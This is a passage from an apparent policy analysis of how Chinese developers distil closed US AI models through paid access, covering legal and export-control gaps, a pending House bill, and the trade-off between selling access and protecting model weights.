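No American law specifically forbids distillation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms bar customers from using outputs to train competing models, but breaking them is a private contract matter, and a Chinese developer that used false names would be difficult to sue. Paying with stolen cards is a crime whatever the purpose, but it is less clear whether the copying itself is theft. US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. The regulators said they were open to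 acting in such cases but made no firm commitment.

Export law offers little more help, since it is doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. The government could put the companies on the Entity List. In mid-June Reuters reported plans to list more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but Uren writes that the administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. By mid-October the administration had listed nobody over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

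A bill on distillation, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), is before the House. It was not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to pass it and to list the developers involved. Hansen argues that this would allow more time to develop American models safely. Penalties might deter a company like Alibaba, which has investors and business in the United States, but a developer that the US government has already cut off from the best chips has less to lose.

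### What a developer gives away by selling access

Others can use distillation to copy part of what a closed model can do, even if the company selling access to it keeps every copy of the weights safe. Chip controls do not prevent this either, because the model produces its answers on chips in the company's own data centres. If distillation takes a few months, it limits the lead that the two policies can protect, however well both work.

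The surest defence against distillation is not to sell the model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. Delaying the sale also helps, because a rival cannot start collecting the model's answers until then. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a rival that needs five months to distil it will be eight months behind rather than five.

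A developer that holds a model back loses revenue that would help fund the next one. The licence requirement for Fable was an extreme case. It would probably have stopped Chinese companies from distilling the model, as Uren notes, but only because nobody could use it. Rivals also can't collect answers from a withheld model, so stealing the weights becomes the quickest way to get its capabilities. Developers that hold back their best models to prevent distillation therefore need stronger weight security than those that sell access to theirs.
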